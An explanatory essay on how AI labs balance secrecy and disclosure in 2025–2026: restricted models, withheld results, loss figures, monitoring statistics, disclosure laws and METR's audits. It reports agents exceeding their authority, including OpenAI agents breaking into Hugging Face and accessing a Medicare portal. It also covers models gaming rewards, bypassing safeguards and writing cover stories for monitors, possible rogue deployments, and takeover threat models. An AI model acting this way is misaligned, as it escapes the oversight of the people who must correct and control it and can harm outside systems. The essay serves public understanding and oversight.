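The Financial Times reported in July 2025, citing people close to OpenAI, that the company had tightened its security after DeepSeek released R1. It kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection, installed fingerprint scanners on some rooms and blocked outgoing connections unless staff had specific approval. OpenAI had begun limiting who could know about a project earlier, while it was developing o1, when employees could discuss that project in shared offices only with colleagues who had been admitted to it.

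This resembles Conjecture's lists of who may know each secret. It may have preserved OpenAI's lead while o1 was in development, but once OpenAI announced that reinforcement learning had worked, security measures such as fingerprint scanners could not keep that fact from DeepSeek.

In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had bound some staff in Britain to non-compete agreements of up to a year, during which it paid them not to work for a rival. By Aschenbrenner's estimate, an engineer's knowledge falls behind by a factor of three in a year. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most non-compete agreements.

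Labs there rely more on trade-secret law. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a method qualifies as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Publishing the method ends the protection. Limiting who can read about it strengthens a later claim, so a lab has a legal reason to compartmentalize its projects even if it isn't worried about spies. The Act lets a rival use a method that it discovered independently or worked out from a product it obtained lawfully. It also forbids courts from barring someone from a job merely because of what that person knows.

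The best-known cases have involved files. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI staff to get the company's secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because it contained too little detail about what OpenAI had done, but allowed xAI to revise it.

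### What the protection costs

People who don't know about a project can't notice its mistakes. The physicist Richard Feynman described an example from the wartime bomb project in his lecture "Los Alamos from Below". To keep the project secret, the army had not told workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant what the material was for or how it behaved. Emilio Segrè, visiting from Los Alamos, found them handling uranium in water without knowing that water slows neutrons and so makes a chain reaction possible with much less uranium. Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the army let Feynman explain the danger. The army agreed, and the engineers then redesigned the plant. An AI lab could make a similar mistake if it won't tell the people who test its models how a new training method works.

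Hiding the chain of thought has a drawback outside the lab too. O'Shei, a software developer, argued that the chain of thought is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, so customers who can't read it may not stop the process before it does damage. By November 2026 OpenAI had made its models' hidden reasoning much harder to extract. In its own tests, extraction attempts succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning as well.

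Outside researchers can still study the reasoning of open models such as R1, but their findings may not apply to the closed models that most people use. They are losing access to closed models' reasoning while the reasoning text is also becoming less informative. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' reasoning to become harder to monitor over time, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*.

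Defences against distillation can also hinder safety testing. To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at one narrow ability, but an independent evaluator would test a model the same way. The US agencies advise companies that suspect a user of distillation to vary their answers, limit the depth of the reasoning or switch the user to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). If a company mistook an evaluator for a distiller, the evaluator could publish results for the wrong model without ever finding out.

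## 2026: Models and results kept inside the labs

In 2026 labs began to withhold whole models or a model's most dangerous capabilities. Withholding a model prevents rivals from training on its answers, but the labs gave hacking and loss of control as their reasons, rather than copying. They kept using these models for their own work, a practice called internal deployment.

### Three restricted models

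On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model so far, and said it would not make it generally available. In tests, the model had worked without human help to find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the same skill can help people repair software or attack it. Anthropic therefore offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 40. For most of the partners it added later, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

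Anthropic published more than 200 pages about a model that very few people could use. Most of them cover what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Anthropic described the training data only as a "proprietary mix" of web text, other datasets and material written by other models.

Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* called Mythos Preview the first major language model since GPT-2 to have its general release delayed over fears that it would disrupt society. A head start helps defenders more with Mythos than it did with GPT-2, because programmers can patch the flaws that Mythos finds. Logan Graham of Anthropic expected other companies to release models with similar abilities in six to 18 months. Less than five months later, OpenAI described much the same ability in one of its models. OpenAI also restricted access, and the two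 companies' tests are not directly comparable.

Some security experts doubted the most alarming claims about Mythos, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, Willison found the risks credible and thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

Anthropic noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous models, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, so it could reverse that decision without breaking the policy. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology questions (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). It offered Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to the organisations that already had access. This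 resembles the staged release of GPT-2, except that Anthropic varied the safeguards and the users instead of the model's size.

OpenAI restricted part of GPT-6 Astra. In August it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when told only the goal. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra had combined flaws in a browser so that opening a file was enough to let it run commands on the user's computer.

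General customers got Astra with safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around these safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also relied on filters and monitoring separate from the model's own refusals.

OpenAI gave the full cyber capabilities to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI regards sales of AI for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. As with GPT-3, restricted access can be both a safeguard and something to sell. Without the names, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI chose the testers for the importance of their systems or for their value as customers.

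OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model to date", partly because it was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within such limits.

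| Model | What the lab withheld | From whom | Danger it cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The whole model | Everyone except selected partners | Hacking by users |
| GPT-6 Astra | The most advanced cyber capabilities | Everyone except selected testers | Hacking by users, and unauthorised actions by the model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The planned release | The public | Unauthorised actions by the model |

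Choosing users carefully can prevent them from hacking with a model, but it protects much less against a model that exceeds its instructions, because the lab's own staff and networks are exposed to it first. OpenAI acknowledged that this danger exists during internal development as well as after release. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI software company, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its training computers.

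Labs also keep models to themselves for more ordinary reasons. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which seemed more powerful than Mythos and which staff used "heavily" for coding, data generation and multi-step tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to release. A lab may therefore hold back a stronger model without considering it too dangerous to sell. But the public had to rely on Anthropic's assessment of Model 2, in which the company was less confident than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

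### Theorems without the model

In September 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Later that month it said the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but did not name them. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from the model, in 372 groups of related results.

Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI published supporting material with the results, including estimates of the computing used and summaries of the model's reasoning. The reasoning summaries covered only 10 of the families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An advisory group of mathematicians set up by OpenAI had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the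 prompts and the computing behind such results. OpenAI did not name the model, and it withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem.

OpenAI published 372 families of results and disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, or roughly 11 for each published family. This ratio isn't a success rate, because OpenAI published only what it judged significant and a family can contain several results. Disclosing the number of problems is still useful, because a reader who saw only the 372 families might think the model rarely fails.

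Mathematicians can check a proof without the model that wrote it. OpenAI translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before. People must still check that the code states the intended problem and that the proof doesn't rest on a hidden assumption, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important.

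About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version soon after publication, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The rest depend on ordinary review, which can take years. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* noted that the advisory group has not endorsed the findings.

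OpenAI's account of how the model found the proofs is much harder to check. The company said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. But a finished proof looks the same whether the model wrote it at the first attempt or the hundredth, and however much people helped. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI says it is working on a release but has given no date.

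On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. Scott Alexander had used this problem in 2015 to illustrate how suddenly AI might surpass people. The hypothesis states that the Riemann zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. The function's zeros are closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean proof of about 17 million lines instead of a conventional paper.

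The check took a day, and on 21 November the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its mathematical library, certified both the statement and the proof of the classical hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that he had verified the proof on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications. Alpöge also claims a proof of a generalised version about a wider family of functions, which the certificate does not cover.

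The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. James Maynard of Oxford was delighted but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof without fully understanding it, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026).

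| Claim | What outsiders can check | What they can't check | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's results with a Lean version | The logic and the statement of the problem | How the model found the proof, and with how much help | Review of novelty and importance continues |
| OpenAI's other results | The written argument | The same | Mostly awaiting review |
| The Riemann hypothesis | The logic and the statement of the problem | Which Claude, how many attempts, how much computing | Classical version certified, prize undecided |

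The Riemann proof is thus better supported than most of OpenAI's manuscripts, but outsiders know less about how it was produced. Alpöge wrote that he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. His announcement did not identify the version of Claude, and Anthropic declined to comment. The proof appeared in the week Anthropic went public. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said he could not bear to wait any longer. His motives don't affect the proof's validity, but investors had no way to find out what the model could do for a less gifted user.

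Rivals can learn from the theorems even without access to the models. In one of its October manuscripts, OpenAI claims that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The result Anthropic's employee announced about six weeks later, the Riemann hypothesis, is much stronger because it rules out all zeros with real part greater than 1/2. One problem is a poor measure of which lab is ahead, but each lab learned from the other's announcement that results of this kind were within reach.

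### Staff who would keep the strongest models inside

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources described the debates to Mills. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

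The sources worried that more capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, which can include bypassing safeguards. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, the chain of thought has become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI had left o1's reasoning unpolished so that it could be monitored.

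None of these people gave their names, and some worked outside the two companies, so it's unclear how many employees share their view. But public statements support it. Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and OpenAI's reported reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a failure of control.

One proposal is to reserve the strongest models for internal use and sell products made with their help in science, mathematics and business. The public would get the benefits in roughly the way mathematicians got OpenAI's proofs. This would not necessarily hurt a company, because it could use its best model to build the next one while rivals could not copy it. Some of Mills's sources feared that executives would put profit before safety, and keeping models internal would not remove that temptation.

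Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. It also said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Good evidence supports Anthropic's point. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, mainly because it worried that the model might damage the company's own systems. It had never held such a review before. The model passed, but Anthropic found problems in its safety procedures only after employees had begun using the model.

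### The case against secret development

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued against keeping such work secret. He expected the leaders of the first AGI project to hide the AGI for months while they used it to automate their research and build stronger systems. They would fear a public backlash, faster competition, and perhaps being shut down by the government.

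Kokotajlo guessed that leading labs usually announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after its staff had used it for six weeks. That is shorter than his estimate, but he counts from when the capability first exists, and Mythos had some of its abilities before staff began using it.

Kokotajlo's main concern was safety. In a secret project, perhaps a few dozen people would check whether the AI does what its makers intend, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Some failures are easy to find and fix, but others lead the AI to hide them. If the AI is more capable than its makers and has wide access to their systems, one such hidden failure could be catastrophic. He thought the most likely result was a misaligned AI that the people in charge believed to be safe. He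 estimated that opening the evidence to outsiders would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

He also worried that a small group could use an AI that obeyed it to take over a government. Even well-meaning people might hold on to power because they feared a trial for earlier reckless decisions. He expected the project's leaders to bring in the US president, since a president who already knew about the project would be more likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor. Government involvement might therefore help keep the project secret instead of providing a check on the lab.

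In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, likewise warned that a lab could lose control of a misaligned model by using it for AI research, and that a company could gather great power without anyone outside noticing. The report also found that almost no rules governed how labs used their most advanced models internally. Most oversight began only when a model was released, which does little good if the model has already helped to build its successor.

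The public also can't react to events it doesn't know about. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August, at least a month later, and took between 10 and 40 more days to report it to Australia, on 10 September. Unless officials had noticed the access themselves, they could not investigate it for more than two months. A duty to report incidents quickly could have shortened the delay after OpenAI found out, but not the earlier one, which was a matter of monitoring.

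Kokotajlo used to accept the usual argument against openness, that it makes competitors race harder. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would learn about an American AGI project whether or not the American public did. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Cottier found that GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind, but those labs had doubted that large language models were worth the money. By 2026 no leading lab doubted this, so Cottier's finding doesn't contradict Kokotajlo.

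A competitor that is already convinced can still learn which approach works, or use the news to raise money. A small lab or an open-weight developer probably can't spy as well as the Soviet Union did, so it may gain much more from an announcement than a foreign government would. Kokotajlo admitted that his proposals would let bad actors learn some things sooner, and he was less confident in the policies than in the argument for them.

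He wanted labs to report their best internal test results, publish the reasons they consider their models safe, and let employees criticise those reasons freely. He also wanted at least 10,000 outside researchers to have monitored access to every model a lab still uses internally, but he did not want labs to publish their models' weights.

Access on that scale would be hard to reconcile with the labs' defences against distillation. If each of the 10,000 outsiders passed on one answer, a rival would have about twice as many as the Shanghai researchers took from o1. Monitoring would catch a researcher who asked thousands of similar questions but probably not one who copied a few useful replies. Neither the figures Kokotajlo wanted on internal capabilities nor a published safety argument would give a distiller anything to train on.

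Labs already do some of this. Anthropic disclosed that Model 2 existed, and government organisations were among the outside testers of Mythos Preview. But a lab that discloses more than its rivals bears the disadvantages alone, and labs can stop voluntary disclosures when they become embarrassing. Kokotajlo therefore wanted public reporting requirements for every company, so that none could train AGI in secret without breaking a commitment or the law.

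## 2025 and 2026: Labs disclose progress while guarding methods

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published internal figures on how fast their models were improving and how much of their research was being done by AI. A year earlier, Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* had criticized OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. The new figures partly provide the reports on internal progress that Kokotajlo wanted, but neither company explained how it had made that progress.

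### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay "Perplexity and Intelligence". In it, OpenAI disclosed how well its models since GPT-3.5 could predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Labs usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to the Hindustan Times.

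Suppose a model reads a text and gives the next four correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Its *cross-entropy loss* is the average of −ln *p* over those tokens:

(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 4 = 1.15.

*Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 3.2, which means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Pachocki reported "log-perplexity", which is another name for the loss.

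| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| A later model given open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | "Groundbreaking" results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | New abilities he could not predict |

(The perplexities assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.)

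These small differences compound with each token. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the newer model gives a typical run of ten tokens about ten times the probability that GPT-3.5 gave it. For 100 tokens, the factor is about ten billion.

Pachocki measured the models on OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training data. He chose this test because OpenAI relied on it most to track progress. Code is more predictable than most prose, so the figures can't be compared with another lab's results on ordinary text.

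Pachocki admitted that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He published them anyway because he thought the industry urgently needed shared safety measures. His models had started to solve one open mathematics problem after another once the loss reached about 0.76, and he thought something similar could happen in pretraining research as early as 2027. AI would then find better ways to build AI, and he did not expect work on alignment and monitoring to keep up.

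OpenAI's loss had already fallen much faster in 2026. Pachocki attributed this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. But he said AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

### A limit based on loss

Pachocki proposed that labs agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to exceed it until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone, such as finding a successor to monitoring a model's chain of thought. Further limits would follow. He also wanted labs to agree on how to test models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and how to challenge the argument that they are safe, before anyone used them.

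A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it accounts for more efficient training methods, which can let a lab build a much stronger model with the same number of chips. A lab can also measure loss during pretraining, before it knows what the finished model will be able to do.

But Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, PYMNTS noted. He also did not say how labs would measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman backed the proposal and called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

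Pachocki himself listed the measure's main weaknesses. The most serious is that it leaves out progress made after pretraining. A chain of thought makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, even though OpenAI built o1 and its other reasoning models in those years. If the only limit were on loss, a lab could stop just short of it and keep making its models stronger with reinforcement learning, so the proposal's "other measurements" would matter at least as much as perplexity.

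Losses are also difficult to compare between labs. Taylor and McCoy explain in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that labs divide text into tokens in different ways, which changes the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80. If one lab's software divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 80, the first model's loss per token is 0.8 and the second's is 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the passage removes this difference, but the results still aren't comparable if the labs test their models on different passages.

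Microsoft avoided both problems because it used the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use its test data. It reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Other labs would need a shared test, and someone would have to stop them from training on it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low perplexity doesn't prove that a model is accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the less accurate of two models can have the lower perplexity. Suppose two models each answer ten questions with two options. The first gets eight right but always gives its answer a probability of 99 per cent, so its two mistakes raise its loss to 0.93. The second gets only seven right but always gives its answer a probability of 60 per cent, and its loss is 0.63. This is a good reason not to rank two similar models by perplexity alone. It matters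 less for a long series of models from one lab, in which large falls in loss have come with obvious gains in ability.

Deciding where to set the limit is harder. Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss is 0.60, but about a sixth if it is 0.30. Pachocki also acknowledged that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. He extrapolated his range of 0.68 to 0.70 from a handful of models, and a dangerous ability could appear before the loss falls that far.

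### What rivals learn from the figures

The figures are a mild information hazard. They show rivals how far ahead OpenAI is, which can make a race more or less dangerous depending on how close the competitors are and how much a small edge matters. They also give any lab that can test its own model in the same way, as Microsoft did, a rough loss to aim for if it wants similar results in mathematics.

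In the essay, Pachocki did not describe the architecture, training data or algorithms, or say how much computing power each model took. Most rivals also can't run the same test, because OpenAI has not published the code it uses.

The chart's shape may be more useful to rival labs than its numbers. For almost three years, OpenAI's gains came mostly from work done after pretraining, and a rival could reasonably have concluded that further pretraining would help little. The chart shows that pretraining began to produce gains again in 2026. A lab unsure how to divide its budget might now spend more on pretraining, much as Google and DeepMind invested more in large language models after GPT-3. The effect is probably smaller this time, because every leading lab already knew from the published scaling laws that more computing lowers the loss, and could see that OpenAI's newest models were unusually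 strong.

OpenAI also had something to gain. A company that is ahead can impress customers and investors by showing its lead, and a common limit would also bind its rivals. Pachocki's stated reason may still be true, but OpenAI had less to lose from the disclosure than a lab with embarrassing figures would have had.

### How much of its research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

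The first of these, the R&D Automation Index, uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

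Anthropic produced the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI and the lack of a standard method. If another lab counted tasks differently and also reported 26 per cent, the two figures would not be comparable. The trend within Anthropic is more informative, provided the company keeps rating work in the same way.

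The index also doesn't measure how much faster the research is going. If Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead, so the real figure could be much higher.

Anthropic also disclosed figures on oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 out of a billion. A second system reviewed work afterwards, flagging about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks and sending about 50 of them to people. Without knowing how many harmful actions the monitors missed, outsiders can't tell whether so few decisions were blocked because the agents behaved well or because the monitors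 worked poorly.

During one week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development. Anthropic called this a conservative estimate and pointed out that some safety research depends more on people than on computers.

These figures would do little to help a rival build a model. A rival could learn from them that using AI heavily in research is practical, but not how Anthropic organises the work. Anthropic tells the public more than OpenAI does about automation and oversight, but less about the models themselves. By late November it had not published loss figures like Pachocki's, perhaps partly because it went public that month and US securities law restricts what a company can say around a share offering.

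### What the law requires

Companies can stop publishing voluntary figures whenever they like. Three sets of rules now require some disclosure.

| Rules | Status in late 2026 | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
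| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar documents | Incident reports, normally within 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation, and risk and incident reports for the most powerful models |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

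A developer can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 mostly requires openness about safety, and it doesn't require developers to publish a model's architecture, size or training method.

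Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, if its behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. People could disagree about whether a given break-in meets that test.

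The reports also go to the state, not the public. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in September that the company had no formal policy for telling the public about serious incidents. "That's the big issue," he told Axios in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, adding that other labs lacked one too. In the same article, Alex Bores, a New York legislator and sponsor of the RAISE Act, accused technology companies of calling for restraint while paying lobbyists to oppose it. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states.

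The European rules require more detail about methods. Developers of general-purpose models must document a model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and computing, which is much of what OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and officials must protect any trade secrets in it. Businesses that build on a model get a shorter version. The public gets only a summary of the training data, though this is still more than most labs had published.

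A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most powerful models agree to send the AI Office reports on each model's risks, and to publish summaries if doing so would help reduce those risks. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

None of this helps if a company's reports are wrong and nobody inside can say so. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that companies "both do the homework and grade the homework" when there are no whistleblowers or auditors.

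SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law to the authorities or to responsible managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem while training a model may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't protect talking to journalists, as the employees who told Mills about their fears did. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

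Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an employee can't be held liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a US official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. An employee could therefore show an official the details of a secret training method that seemed to break the law, but this protection wouldn't apply if the method were merely dangerous.

### Informing some people without informing everyone

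Confidential reports are one way to reconcile oversight with secrecy. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could cover models the public has never heard of. They reveal nothing to rivals if the state keeps them secure, but they are useful only if the officials who read them know enough to spot a weak argument.

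Independent specialists can also examine a lab and publish their conclusions without revealing the secrets behind them. METR, a non-profit that grew out of the evaluation team at Christiano's research centre, did this for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main finding was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing about it.

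The project showed that such access can still leave out a lot. In the July essay *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who helped run the project, explained that METR had to justify every question by linking it to the risk of misaligned AI. METR could ask the companies whether their models reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four said no. But it could not ask them to describe their training in detail, so it had little chance of finding a danger it hadn't already thought of.

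Lawyers and communications staff checked the companies' answers, and the companies could redact the report. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When the group could talk to a wider range of experts, those experts raised many new considerations. This resembles the problem at Oak Ridge, where the people who could have spotted the danger didn't have the information.

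METR then spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. The main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI.

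Employees thought that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but this is weaker evidence because it comes from interviews and informal polls. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in its February risk report, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

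Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced his statement that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. As with GPT-4, the same redaction served both commercial and safety purposes. The safety reason is stronger here than in 2023, because a method that doubles the speed of AI research would be a serious idea hazard if it spread to every lab.

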